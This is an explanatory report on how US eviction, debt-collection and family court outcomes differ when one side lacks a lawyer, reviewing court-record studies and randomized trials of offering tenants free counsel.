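# Litigation outcomes when one side lacks a lawyer or equal resources

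## How adversarial courts work and who has a lawyer in them

Representation in litigation is unequal when only one party has a lawyer, or when one party's lawyer is much better funded. This is normal in US eviction and debt-collection courts, and it happens in many family cases. These courts use an adversarial process, in which opposing parties gather and present the evidence and arguments, and a neutral judge decides based on what they present. A party with a good case can therefore lose by presenting it badly or not at all. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to measure how much difference a lawyer makes, mostly by studying court records and occasionally by offering lawyers to randomly chosen litigants. Some AI researchers have proposed safeguards with a similar structure, in which AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge. Courts are one of the few settings where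 people have observed this kind of contest between badly matched sides.

### From summons to judgment

In a hypothetical California case, a tenant stops paying rent after the heater breaks and the landlord ignores it. Only the landlord has a lawyer. The lawyer files a complaint, and a process server hands the tenant a copy with a summons. According to California Courts' *Ask for a default judgment*, a guide for landlords, the tenant now has ten court days to file a written response, or about twenty days if the server left the papers with someone else or posted them at the home.

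If a tenant does not respond to an eviction case, the court takes no action until the landlord's lawyer requests a default judgment, which is a judgment against a party who did not answer the claim or did not appear. The tenant may still answer late until that request is filed, but cannot once the court enters the default. A landlord who wants only the property back for now, and leaves the unpaid rent for later, can get the judgment from the clerk by filing correctly completed forms. The lawyer then takes a writ of possession to the sheriff, and the whole process can happen without a judge reading the complaint. Eviction cases often go this way. In most jurisdictions, over half of tenants do not respond or take part, according to *Right to Counsel*, a guide from the National Low Income Housing Coalition.

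Suppose instead that the tenant answers. The official form, California Courts' *Answer—Unlawful Detainer* (2024), has a box for each defense, and the tenant must tick the right ones and write brief facts in support. If the tenant doesn't mention the broken heater here, it will most likely never come into the case, because the landlord has no reason to bring it up and the court doesn't send anyone to look. Filing an answer is also the only way for the tenant to get before a judge, according to LSNC's *Answer Packet* (2025), a legal-aid kit for tenants in northern California.

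Even then, the court sets a trial date only if one side requests it, and a jury hears the case only if one side requests one and pays $150 or obtains a fee waiver. The tenant has to know to file a motion to quash service if the server delivered the papers improperly, or a demurrer if the complaint leaves out something the law requires. California Courts' *What happens if your tenant files a response* advises landlords who receive either of these to get legal help right away because they are complex.

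The two sides can settle at any point by agreeing to end the case, perhaps with a payment plan or a move-out date. The tenant would be bargaining with a professional. Without a settlement, the landlord wins by default if the tenant misses the trial, even if the tenant never knew the date. LAFLA's *Unlawful Detainer Ex Parte Application and Motion to Set Aside* (2023), a Los Angeles legal-aid guide, notes that it is difficult to prove the notice never arrived. The tenant must then ask the court to undo the judgment. There is no court form for this request, the tenant can make it only once, and getting more time before the sheriff comes requires a separate request, according to California Courts' *Ask for a set aside after an eviction judgment*.

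### The assumption behind the process

Relying on the parties in this way makes sense only if each side can find what helps its case and present it to the judge. If both can, the judge doesn't need to investigate, because each party has good reason to look for what the other would rather not disclose.

American courts call this division of labor party presentation. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously threw out an appeals court ruling that had struck down a criminal statute on a constitutional ground the defendant never raised. The appeals court had invited outside groups to argue the point. Justice Ginsburg's opinion says the system rests on the premise that parties with competent counsel know what is best for them and are responsible for advancing the facts and arguments that entitle them to win. That premise assumes the parties have lawyers. Ginsburg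 called the principle "supple, not ironclad", and noted that when courts have departed from it in criminal cases, they have usually done so to protect a self-represented ("pro se") litigant, a person who takes part in a case without a lawyer. The Court enforced the principle again in *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), reversing an order for a new trial because the lower court had granted it on a claim the prisoner never made.

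In some other legal systems, the judge does more of the work. In a German civil case the parties still choose the claims and plead the facts, but the judge leads the questioning of witnesses and points out gaps in what a party has submitted. Ginsburg's opinion quotes a 1960 comparison by the legal scholar Benjamin Kaplan, who contrasted American reliance on the "free-wheeling energies of counsel" with German trust in "a judge of paternalistic bent". French criminal procedure goes further in serious cases, where an investigating judge collects evidence for and against the suspect. An investigating judge can miss things or settle on a theory too early, errors that the opponent is expected to catch in an adversarial system. But a judge who looks for evidence depends less on the weaker party's ability to find it.

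### No general right to a free lawyer

In the United States, a poor defendant facing prison gets a lawyer at public expense, but a poor tenant, debtor or parent generally does not. The leading case is *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981), in which a North Carolina county asked a court to end Abby Gail Lassiter's parental rights to her son. Lassiter, who was serving a prison sentence of 25 to 40 years, came to the hearing without a lawyer and cross-examined the county's social worker herself. The judge disallowed many of her questions because they were really arguments. The social worker firmly repeated her earlier testimony, and the judge ended Lassiter's parental rights.

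The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that due process had not been violated. The majority began from a presumption that the Constitution requires a free lawyer only when the losing party may lose physical liberty. A court must weigh that presumption against the private interest at stake, the government's interest, and the risk that the procedure will produce a wrong decision. On that risk, the majority said the adversary system presupposes that accurate results come from an "equal contest of opposed interests", and it accepted that the contest may become "unwholesomely unequal" without lawyers on both sides. But it thought, based on a record that Lassiter had helped to make without a lawyer, that her case raised no especially difficult law and that a lawyer could not have changed the outcome.

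The Court left trial judges to decide, case by case, whether a parent in a parental-rights case should have an appointed lawyer. Later writers often state the holding too broadly. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a ruling that the right to counsel does not extend to civil matters. For evictions and debts, where nobody's liberty is at stake, the practical result is much the same as under that broader reading. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the Court declined to make a lawyer automatic even for a parent facing jail over unpaid child support.

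### Who has a lawyer

The most widely quoted figures on who has a lawyer in eviction cases come from the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, an advocacy group. Its *Eviction representation statistics for landlords and tenants absent special intervention* (2023) compiles local studies from about 40 jurisdictions. On average, 4% of tenants and 83% of landlords had a lawyer. The group's website now lists the landlord figure as 84%. An older rule of thumb was 10% of tenants and 90% of landlords.

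| Place | Tenants with a lawyer | Landlords with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Nashville | 0.37% | 100% |
| New York City, before its right to counsel | 1% | 95% |
| Kern County, California | 1% | 59% |
| Chicago | 11% | 79% |
| Maine | 20% | 81% |

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The averages count each place once, so Nashville weighs as much as New York City. The underlying studies also differ in method and date. For example, the list has 11% of Chicago tenants with a lawyer, while Collinson and colleagues report 3% for Cook County, which contains Chicago. Data on suburban and rural courts are scarce, and landlords there may use lawyers less, or send trained agents who are not lawyers. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), through which Congress funds civil legal aid, says only that landlords nationally are four times as likely as tenants to have a lawyer, while the coalition's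 averages imply a ratio of about twenty to one. If most landlords have lawyers, a ratio of four to one would require roughly a fifth of tenants to have them too, and only Maine comes close to that on the coalition's list. Nobody disputes that landlords have lawyers more often than tenants do, but the size of the national gap is uncertain.

Debt cases look similar where good records exist. In nearly 2.5 million Virginia debt-collection cases from 2018 through 2023, 79% of collectors and 2% of consumers had a lawyer, according to LSC's *Legal Representation in Virginia*. Family courts are less one-sided. *Do Lawyers Matter?* (Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski, 2016) notes that self-represented cases outnumber represented ones there, and that in many self-represented cases neither party has a lawyer.

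Some places now give tenants a right to counsel, which is a law that promises a free lawyer to eligible people in a class of cases. NCCRC's *Tenant Right to Counsel* counts 28 jurisdictions with such a law for tenants: 21 cities, two counties and five states. There are often too few lawyers to fulfill the promise. New York City passed the first of these laws in 2017, but in March 2025 only 30% of tenants facing eviction there had a lawyer, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Evictions Up, Representation Down* (2025). *Disrupting the Eviction System* (Benfer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) describes one program whose budget paid for two extra lawyers, who handled 200 cases in a system with 6,000 filings a year. It also found that in every jurisdiction the tenant has to contact the program first.

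The help a tenant gets at the end of that process also varies. In full representation, a lawyer handles the whole case, from first papers to judgment or settlement. In limited assistance, also called unbundled assistance, a lawyer helps with part of it, such as drafting the answer or appearing for one day. Many program reports count both as "legal help", so readers can easily mistake a study of one for evidence about the other.

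### Why a plain comparison misleads

People with lawyers do better than people without them in most published comparisons. In the Virginia debt cases, consumers with a lawyer were 11 times as likely to win a judgment as those without. NCCRC reports that tenants in Philadelphia lost by default in 1.7% of cases when they had a lawyer and 35.5% when they did not.

Neither figure measures how much lawyers change outcomes, because people who get lawyers differ from those who do not in ways that also affect their results. A tenant who ignores the summons is likely to default and is also unlikely to meet a lawyer, so some of the Philadelphia gap would exist even if the lawyers made no difference. Martin and von Geldern (2026), in *No Right to Counsel*, analyzed 970 eviction cases in Washington State and found that filing a written response strongly predicted whether a tenant got a lawyer. Taylor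 Poppe and Rachlinski point out that the merits of a case matter too, because people may be more willing to pay for a lawyer when they have a good claim, and lawyers may prefer to take such claims.

Selection can also make lawyers look harmful. In a Minnesota study that Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski review, 28.1% of juveniles with lawyers were removed from their homes by the courts, compared with 10.3% of those without. Some of this gap exists because juveniles facing more serious charges are more likely to get a lawyer. That may not explain all of it, since the gap persisted when the researcher compared juveniles with similar offenses and prior records. But such comparisons adjust only for recorded differences, and court files rarely record how damning the evidence was or how organized the client was.

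Random assignment avoids this problem. When a legal-aid office has more applicants than its lawyers can take, it can hold a lottery. Chance alone decides who gets an offer, so the winners and losers are alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody recorded. Where there was no lottery, researchers look for a natural experiment, an outside event that approximates random assignment. For example, New York City phased in free lawyers by ZIP code, so economists can compare how outcomes changed on either side of a boundary, provided both sides would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

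A lottery can assign only the offer of a lawyer, since some winners never call back and some losers find a lawyer elsewhere. Randomized studies therefore estimate two effects. The effect of the offer is the difference in results between everyone offered a lawyer and everyone not offered one, whether or not they accepted. The effect of use is the estimated difference a lawyer made for those who had one because of the offer.

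Here is an invented trial with 200 tenants, half of whom win the lottery. Nobody in the losing half finds a lawyer.

| Group | Tenants | Still housed |
|---|---|---|
| Offered, used a lawyer | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Offered, did not use one | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| All offered | 100 | 52 (52%) |
| Not offered | 100 | 40 (40%) |

The effect of the offer is 52 minus 40, or 12 percentage points. If the offer did nothing for the 40 tenants who ignored it, all of the extra 12 tenants still housed must be among the 60 who used a lawyer. Twelve out of 60 is 20%, so the effect of use is 20 points. In general:

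effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (share using a lawyer when offered − share using one when not offered)

In this example, the effect is 12 ÷ (0.60 − 0) = 20 points. If 10 of the 100 lottery losers had found lawyers elsewhere, the same 12-point difference would have implied an effect of 12 ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 24 points. Within the offered group, 70% of tenants who used a lawyer kept their homes, compared with 25% of those who didn't. That 45-point gap is more than twice the true effect because the tenants who took up the offer were more likely to keep their homes anyway.

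The division depends on three assumptions besides a fair lottery. First, the offer must affect outcomes only through the lawyer. If a landlord settles on hearing that the tenant has won a free lawyer, but the lawyer never appears, the formula wrongly includes that settlement in the effect of lawyers' work. Second, the offer must not cause anyone to avoid lawyers. Third, one tenant's lawyer must not change another tenant's case, which is doubtful once lawyers become common. Benfer and colleagues heard from people in several jurisdictions that judges had stopped routinely approving evictions after tenants gained a right to counsel. In a trial, a change like that would also help the tenants without an offer and make the measured effect smaller.

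With 100 tenants in each group, the 12-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance alone. The 20-point estimate applies only to the 60 tenants who got a lawyer because of the offer, not to the 40 who ignored it or to tenants who never applied for help.

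## Debt cases lost because the defendant never answers

Defendants in debt courts lose far more often by making no argument than by making a poor one. In *Debt Collection Report*, Gordley, Stafford and colleagues (2023) compiled five years of records from Texas justice courts, which hear small claims. Of roughly 598,000 judgments in debt cases, 62% were default judgments. About 12% followed a trial or hearing before a judge or hearing officer, and 199 judgments followed a jury trial.

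Defendants who lose because they never turn up need a different remedy from those who lose with a weak argument, because a lawyer can help only the second group. *Drawn to Action* (2017), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice, describes volunteer lawyers in Boston who offered free help at a table outside the debt courtrooms. They outnumbered their clients three to one because so few defendants came to court.

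### From the summons to the paycheck

Suppose a Californian stops paying a credit card with $3,000 owing. The bank eventually gives up and sells the account to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and tries to collect the full amount. The average price in 2009 was four cents on the dollar, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited in *Junk Justice* (Holland, 2014), so the company might have paid $120. It often receives little more than a spreadsheet row with a name, a balance and the date of the last payment.

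The debt buyer's lawyer files a complaint, and a process server tries to deliver it with a summons. *More Paper in California* (Aneja, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) found a proof of service on file in 77% of the state's debt cases. The proof shows only that the server reported delivering the papers.

In California, the summons gives the defendant 30 days to respond. Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organization, reported in 2026 that the state has no single form for an answer in a debt case and that filing an answer costs at least $225. A defendant who can't afford the fee must fill in another form, and may have to list the household's income, bank accounts and vehicles. The court papers are also hard to follow. Gordley and colleagues gave mock Texas court papers to 30 people, 87% of them college graduates, with no time limit for reading. The readers understood some basic facts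 about the lawsuit but were confused about how to answer and by when.

If the defendant doesn't answer, the plaintiff's lawyer asks for a default judgment. What the plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. In California, a bank suing over its own credit card needs only a court clerk's approval. Since 2014, a debt buyer has had to file business records that support its claim, with a sworn declaration that they are authentic, and a judge is supposed to review them. But nobody questions the person who signed the declaration, and the court usually doesn't consider defenses that the defendant has to raise, such as the age of the debt. Every state sets a time limit for debt suits, from three years in Mississippi to ten in Rhode Island, but courts typically leave it to the defendant to object that the limit has passed, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' 2020 review, *How Debt Collectors Are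 Transforming the Business of State Courts*.

After the judgment, the creditor can obtain a writ of execution, a court order that lets a sheriff take money from the defendant's bank account or wages. Garnishment can take up to 20% of a weekly paycheck in California and up to 25% in many other states. California law protects some income and savings, but defendants generally have to file a claim to get that protection. Only 3% of those facing garnishment filed one, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Study of Debt Collection Lawsuits in California Shows Reforms’ Impact* (2023).

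### What the court records show

Pew's 2020 review drew on court statistics, interviews and about 70 earlier studies. Where data existed, courts had resolved more than 70% of debt suits by default over the previous decade, and fewer than 10% of defendants had a lawyer. Only two states published any default figures for debt cases in 2018, so the 70% figure is not a national estimate. The number of debt suits grew from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013.

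Holland, who ran a consumer-law clinic at the University of Maryland, worked with students to examine 4,400 Maryland suits filed in 2009 and 2010, drawing 400 at random for each of 11 high-volume debt buyers. About a quarter were dismissed because nobody had served the defendant. Fewer than two in ten of the defendants who were served filed a response. The debt buyers won judgments in almost seven in ten cases, averaging more than $3,000, and over 99% of those judgments came without a trial. Fewer than 2% of defendants had a lawyer. Because each company contributed the same number of cases, the results describe typical practice across the 11 companies rather than the average Maryland debt suit.

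The largest sample comes from California, where *One-Sided Litigation* (Johnson Raba, 2023) analyzed 2.2 million court records from 16 counties and found that defendants took part in fewer than 10% of cases. Between 95% and 99% of defendants had no lawyer. Many states send small debt cases to a small claims court with simpler rules. In California, however, a creditor with a lawyer generally has to sue on the regular civil docket, so even a defendant who owes a few hundred dollars faces full civil procedure.

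| Study | Courts and period | Cases | Defendants who responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland | Maryland, 2009–2010 | 4,400 | Under 20% of those served | Judgment for the debt buyer in almost 70% |
| Johnson Raba | 16 California counties, 2009–2020 | 2.2 million | Under 10% | Judgment for the creditor in 57% |
| Aneja and colleagues | 16 California counties, 2011–2020 | 1.6 million | 8% | Default judgment in 49% |
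| Pew Charitable Trusts | California, published 2026 | Not given | 5.5% | Default judgment in 56% of cases without an answer |

The most recent figures show no sign of improvement. Pew also reported in 2026 that 2.3% of Californians facing a debt suit had a lawyer. The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable, because some studies count all suits, including those the plaintiff failed to serve, while Pew's 56% covers only cases without an answer. In Maryland, excluding unserved cases would raise the debt buyers' success rate from almost 70% to roughly 90%.

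Low default rates can also be misleading, because a defendant who appears may still not get a contested hearing. Holland describes "resolution conferences" in two of Maryland's largest jurisdictions, where defendants met the plaintiff's lawyer in a courtroom with no judge present. For *Default Judgments against Consumers*, Sterling and Schrag (1990) sampled 287 small-claims suits against consumers in Washington, D.C. None went to trial. Default judgments ended 74% of them, the defendant came to court and agreed to pay everything the plaintiff asked for in another 22%, and the plaintiff dropped the remaining 4%.

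### Getting more defendants to respond

The Washington court required defendants only to appear on the date in the summons, not to file a written answer. Three-quarters still lost by default, so removing the paperwork is not enough on its own, though it may help. In Minnesota, plaintiffs can choose between district court, which requires an answer, and conciliation court, which doesn't. *Minnesota Consumer Debt Litigation* (2023) reports default rates of 82% in district court and 54% in conciliation court, though some of that gap may come from the kinds of cases plaintiffs send to each. Pew cites a projection, based partly on Minnesota data, that 5,000 to 12,400 more Californians would come to court if the state dropped its answer requirement.

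A randomized trial gives better evidence that courts can change how many defendants participate. In *The Problem of Default, Part I*, Greiner and Matthews (2015) randomly divided defendants on the Boston Municipal Court's debt docket into three groups. The first received no mailing. The second received a letter from a legal-aid provider, copies of a check-box answer form, addressed envelopes, a map to the courthouse and a sticky note for the calendar. The third received a postcard saying that help was on the way, then the same package with stamps on the return envelopes. The letter included a cartoon figure called Blob and messages such as "You can do this!"

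Both mailings roughly doubled the rate at which defendants filed an answer and the rate at which they attended the first hearing. The postcard and stamps made no detectable difference. The researchers tracked only those two outcomes, so the trial doesn't show whether the extra participants won more often, settled for less or kept more of their wages. *Drawn to Action* argues that defendants who appear have a good chance of winning because many plaintiffs can't produce proof of the debt, but the trial did not test this. The Boston Fed's *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers*, an article about the wider project, said the researchers were also interested in case outcomes and credit scores. If 8% of defendants responded before the mailings, as in California, doubling that rate would still leave 84% who didn't respond.

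Travel time to court also affects whether people default. In Philadelphia's eviction court, tenants usually have to arrive by 8:45 a.m. or lose by default. Hoffman and Strezhnev, in *Longer trips to court cause evictions* (2023), compared tenants with longer and shorter public transit trips to the courthouse. They adjusted for income, rent and racial makeup to separate the effect of travel time from that of poverty. They also used differences in travel time among homes at similar distances. The city has two main subway lines, and homes between five and ten kilometers from the courthouse can be anywhere from 15 to 65 minutes away.

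An extra hour of travel raised the chance of default by 3.8 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on the method. The lowest estimate came from comparing buildings with the same landlord, so it can't be explained by landlords with distant properties filing different kinds of cases. Travel time had no detectable effect in public-housing cases, where the court was more forgiving about lateness, or during the pandemic, when tenants could ask for a remote hearing. Both findings support the explanation, but the samples were much smaller, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. A separate analysis of over 800,000 evictions in Harris County, Texas, which contains Houston, is more convincing. Even among cases from the same building in the same month, tenants were more likely to default when the court assigned them to the more distant courthouse.

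Travel time explains only a small share of default judgments. Hoffman and Strezhnev estimate that if every Philadelphia tenant had lived within ten minutes of the courthouse, there would have been 4,125 to 9,246 fewer default judgments, out of 99,283. They also warn that, in the years they studied, when the landlord came to court too, tenants who appeared lost their homes only slightly less often, and slightly later, than those who defaulted. The same could be true of the Boston defendants, so their final judgments are needed to tell whether appearing helped them.

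### Asking more of the plaintiff

A legislature can make plaintiffs prove more when defendants are absent, rather than try to bring defendants to court. California tried this with its Fair Debt Buying Practices Act, which took effect in January 2014 and created the rules on business records and judicial review. Aneja and colleagues measured the effect using 1,631,054 cases filed between 2011 and 2020. The law covered debt buyers but not original creditors such as banks, so they compared how outcomes changed for the two groups. The two groups' default rates had moved in parallel before 2014, which supports the comparison.

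The law made no lasting difference to the share of defendants who responded, which averaged about 8% over the whole period. But the rate of default judgments for debt buyers fell by about 7 percentage points relative to original creditors, against an average default rate of 49%. The drop began about a year after the law took effect and lasted around three and a half years. After 2019, the difference between the two groups returned to its level before the law. Judgments for debt buyers also temporarily took about ten weeks longer.

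A stricter burden of proof can therefore matter even when no defendant is there to invoke it, probably because the law required judges to check the records. It is less clear why the effect faded. Debt buyers may have learned to attach the right records, in which case the law was working as intended, or judges may have checked less carefully as the forms became routine. The docket data can't separate these explanations because they show that a court entered a default but not whether the attached records proved the debt. There is some evidence of weak checking. Aneja and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, which found that courts had granted almost one in four sampled default judgments without the minimum documents. California's attorney general had complained of the same problem in 2016.

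The law also lets consumers sue debt buyers who break it, but someone has to notice the violation first. Lawyers are more likely to notice than their clients, and among defendants who responded, the share with a lawyer fell by 15 percentage points in debt-buyer cases relative to original-creditor cases. Aneja and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but could not test them. One is that better-documented claims made defendants think a lawyer couldn't help.

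### Whether the lawyer or the response matters more

In Massachusetts in 2023, 52.4% of debt cases with a self-represented defendant ended in a default judgment, compared with 19.7% of those where the defendant had a lawyer, according to state figures. As in the Philadelphia eviction figures, the self-represented group includes everyone who ignored the summons.

*More Than a Lawyer* (Aspromonte, 2026), an undergraduate economics thesis at Claremont McKenna College, covers 531,959 debt cases filed in Los Angeles from 2012 to 2022. It divides defendants into those who defaulted without responding, those who responded on their own and those who hired a lawyer. Default rates were almost the same for defendants who responded on their own (26.5%) and those who hired a lawyer (25.7%). Aspromonte concludes that the main barrier is participation rather than representation.

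The thesis uses three methods to deal with selection. In a logit model, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from recorded characteristics, having a lawyer is associated with a default rate 10 to 13 percentage points lower. Matching each represented defendant with a similar unrepresented one, using facts from before the lawyer became involved, reduces the estimate to 4.7 points. This suggests that much of the first estimate reflected selection, and some of the remaining 4.7 points may too. A third model adds information from the text of the docket. Adjusting for this information could hide part of a lawyer's real effect, because the thesis finds that the docket features most closely tied to having a lawyer, such as extra motions and postponements, result from lawyers' work.

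None of the three methods can show what would happen if more people responded. People who never responded defaulted by definition, so their 100% default rate doesn't show the value of answering. Selection affects who answers as well as who gets a lawyer. The thesis does show that a large gap like the one in Massachusetts can come mostly from combining people who responded with people who never did.

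### Defendants who expect to lose

Some judges have defended high default rates by arguing that most absent defendants may know they owe the money and see no reason to spend a day and a filing fee on a case they would lose. *Consumers in Trouble* (1974), by the sociologist David Caplovitz, reports this defense, and Sterling and Schrag discuss the book. The argument is partly plausible. Caplovitz's team interviewed 1,038 people in Chicago, Detroit and New York whose creditors had sued them, and about 80% had stopped paying because of their own troubles, such as illness or lost income, rather than a dispute with the seller.

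Few of the defendants researchers have asked said they missed court because they had no defense. Sterling and Schrag interviewed 15 Washington consumers with default judgments against them, and only one said that she owed the money and saw no point in arguing. Five said they couldn't leave work, and four said they never got the summons in time. Seven said they had been told not to come, five of them by the finance company suing them, which had agreed to a payment arrangement over the phone and then took the default judgment anyway. This is a tiny sample, and the same company had sued ten of the 15. But Caplovitz's larger survey found something similar. In each city, between 40% and 51% of defaulting defendants thought the case was over after a settlement, or said that a lawyer had advised them to stay away. People may prefer such explanations to admitting that they had no defense, and the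 researchers could rarely check.

The Boston and Philadelphia results don't depend on what defendants say about themselves. If everyone who defaulted had firmly decided that court was pointless, a letter with a cartoon would not have doubled participation, and a slow bus route would not have mattered. The results do fit a milder version of the argument, in which people expect to do badly and so are easily put off by a small obstacle. The results also concern only the people whose behavior changed. Most defendants who received the Boston mailings may have had reasons for staying away that no letter would change.

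Even a defendant who owes the whole debt may gain by turning up. Pew Charitable Trusts examined 400 randomly chosen Missouri and Connecticut cases from 2024 that had ended in an agreement. In 46% of the Missouri cases and 43% of the Connecticut ones, the defendant negotiated a lower principal, usually by between a fifth and a third. Defendants who reach agreements may have steadier incomes or stronger bargaining positions, so the majority who never answer might not do as well if they did. Some might also agree to pay debts they don't owe. It is hard to tell how many default judgments are for the wrong amount or against the wrong person, because the court files contain only the plaintiff's account.

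## What happened when tenants were given lawyers

In Philadelphia, tenants who came to court kept their homes only slightly more often than those who defaulted. Five randomized trials in the United States have tested whether tenants do better when offered full representation by a lawyer. Two found large effects, and two found no difference in how often tenants lost their homes. In the largest trial, in Memphis, lawyers made a big difference for ten months and a much smaller one after that.

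### New York and Massachusetts

The first trial took place in New York City's Housing Court in 1993 and 1994. Carroll Seron and colleagues, who published the results in 2001, recruited tenants waiting in line at the courthouse and offered about half of them a lawyer, while the rest got no help from the study. Courts entered judgments against 22% of the tenants who had lawyers and 51% of those who didn't.

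*Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024), the paper on the Memphis trial, summarizes the earlier trials and puts the effect of offering a lawyer in New York at 20 percentage points, among 257 tenants. That is smaller than the 29-point gap, which may partly reflect selection. Seron's team published no table showing that the two groups were alike at the start. Everyone in the New York trial had already come to court, so the result doesn't apply to tenants who never respond.

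James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy ran two trials in Massachusetts in which a lottery decided which tenants were offered a lawyer. One was in a Housing Court, which specializes in housing cases, and the other was in a District Court, which doesn't. Tenants who lost the lottery still got limited assistance, so neither trial compared having a lawyer with having no help.

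In the Housing Court, 85 tenants were offered full representation. The other 99 got limited help and a referral to a program in which a lawyer represents tenants for a single day. Lawyers spent more hours on the full cases, doing research, meeting clients, requesting housing inspections and negotiating. But according to J-PAL, a research center that summarizes randomized trials, the two groups were equally likely to keep the right to occupy their homes. With so few tenants, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 14 percentage points, so a modest benefit is still possible.

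The District Court trial was even smaller, with 76 tenants offered full representation and 53 given an instructional session and help with forms. About two thirds of the first group kept their homes, compared with about one third of the second. Caspi and Rafkin's summary lists a larger effect, a 58-point fall in judgments. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the 58-point figure measures something other than who kept the home. Both show a large effect, but the legal-aid office had sought out particular tenants, while those in the Housing Court trial mostly applied after hearing of the program by word of mouth. The result may therefore hold only for tenants whose cases a lawyer is especially likely to change.

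### California

California's trial came from a 2009 law that paid for free lawyers in a few counties. *Evaluation of the Sargent Shriver Civil Counsel Act (AB590) Housing Pilot Projects* (Jarvis, Zil and colleagues, 2017) describes how, for one month, programs in Kern, Los Angeles and San Diego counties randomly assigned 280 tenants to full representation and 144 to no help from the program. All the tenants had low incomes, had asked for help, and faced a landlord with a lawyer. The programs left out tenants with federal housing vouchers, because a tenant who lost the case might also lose the voucher.

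The lawyers changed what happened in court:

| | Full representation | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Filed an answer or other response | 91% | 73% |
| Court entered a default | 8% | 16% |
| Raised at least one defense | 84% | 60% |
| Raised the condition of the home as a defense | 65% | 37% |
| Claimed the landlord's notice was defective (Los Angeles only) | 84% | 28% |

Even the comparison group responded to their eviction cases far more often than most tenants do. Jarvis and colleagues warn that people who seek help may be more involved in their cases than the typical unrepresented tenant. Two of the three counties also had self-help centers that helped anyone prepare an answer.

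Landlords still got the property back about as often when tenants were given lawyers. Caspi and Rafkin put the difference in court-ordered possession at one percentage point, in the landlords' favor. The trial was too small to show that the effect is close to zero, though other writers have called this a precise null result. The evaluators reported no standard errors, but with 383 tenants in the analysis the margin of error would be about 10 points either way.

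Another problem with the figure of 383 is that, after the lottery, the evaluators dropped 31 tenants who had been assigned a lawyer but never got full representation, and 10 in the comparison group who found a lawyer elsewhere. In Kern County, this removed 18 of the 35 tenants assigned to representation. The remaining groups are no longer random. The tenants dropped from the group assigned lawyers were probably less organized than average, and those dropped from the comparison group were probably more determined, so removing them should have made the lawyers look better than they were. If so, the exclusions can't explain why the trial found no effect on possession.

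It is also unclear who was eligible. According to Caspi and Rafkin, the 2017 evaluation says Los Angeles tenants got a lawyer only if they passed a screening for vulnerability and the merit of their case. The later report to the legislature, *Sargent Shriver Civil Counsel Act Evaluation* (Jarvis, Lucas and colleagues, 2020), says there was no merit screening at the time.

Advocates have reported the trial as a success. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *All about California's Sargent Shriver Civil Counsel projects* says tenants with lawyers saved almost $1,000 more in rent and were about half as likely to pay the landlord's attorney fees or damages for staying on. It also says they were three times less likely to default, but the court entered defaults against half as many of them as of tenants without lawyers, not a third as many. The San Diego program accepted tenants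 who had already defaulted, so its lawyers may have gotten some of those defaults reversed.

The savings may be real even though possession didn't change. A lawyer can negotiate a settlement in which the tenant leaves, but later and owing less, and a trial that measures only possession would miss those benefits. In Yolo County, which ran a similar program but wasn't in the trial, 310 tenants with full representation had to move. Of these, 76% got a different move-out date, 62% had their rent debt reduced or canceled, and 54% had the eviction record hidden from public view. These figures have no comparison group, so they illustrate the terms lawyers bargain for but don't show how much difference the lawyers made.

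### Memphis

Tennessee law gives tenants few defenses. Any unpaid rent can justify an eviction, and tenants can raise a landlord's failure to make repairs only if they gave notice before withholding rent. In Shelby County, which contains Memphis, 91% of landlords and 5% of tenants had lawyers.

Caspi and Rafkin worked with The Works, a local nonprofit, which advertised free legal help by email, on government websites and by postcard to every address with an eviction filing. Applicants only had to have an eviction case on file, have a court date far enough away for a lawyer to act, and not already have a lawyer. Even so, over half were ineligible, according to the program's own *Right to Counsel A Memphis Pilot Program Report* (2025).

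Through lotteries, 307 tenants were then offered a lawyer for the whole case, while 833 served as controls and received only an email with basic information about their rights. Over 90% of the tenants were Black and about 80% were women. Their incomes were around $1,300 a month, and they paid more than $900 in rent. Two lawyers on the nonprofit's staff took many of the cases. Another 14 lawyers came from ordinary practices in fields such as estates or personal injury. They received brief training and $325 per case.

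The researchers followed each case in court records for 180 days. Of the tenants not offered a lawyer, 61% had an eviction judgment against them in that time. The offer lowered this rate by 13.9 percentage points. It also raised the share of tenants with a program lawyer by 61 points, so having one lowered the eviction judgment rate by about 23 points (13.9 ÷ 0.61). Caspi and Rafkin's estimate, with slightly different statistical adjustments, is 22.5. Having a lawyer also reduced the average amount the court ordered the tenant to pay by $1,196 from $2,311, and made it 17 points more likely that the landlord dropped or settled the case.

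The result depended heavily on when the tenant applied. Shelby County's emergency rental assistance program, which had about $100 million in pandemic funds, typically paid off a tenant's overdue rent and covered some future rent. It closed at the end of 2022, partway through the trial.

| | Whole trial | While assistance lasted (March–December 2022) | After it ended (January–November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
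| Tenants in the trial | 1,140 | 674 | 466 |
| Judgment within 180 days, without an offer | 61% | 57% | 67% |
| Effect of the offer | −13.9 points | −21.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Effect of use | −22.5 points | −36.6 points | −8.0 points |
| Margin of error for the effect of use | ±10 points | ±14 points | ±14 points |
| Effect of use on judgments within 30 days | −29.5 points | −39.0 points | −18.6 points |

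After the assistance ended, lawyers still prevented quick judgments, but by 180 days most of the benefit had gone. The remaining difference could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be as large as 21 points, because splitting the trial in two left fewer tenants in each half and made the estimates less precise. The evidence that the effect shrank is stronger than the evidence that it vanished, since the estimates for the two halves differ by 28.7 points, with a margin of error of 19.

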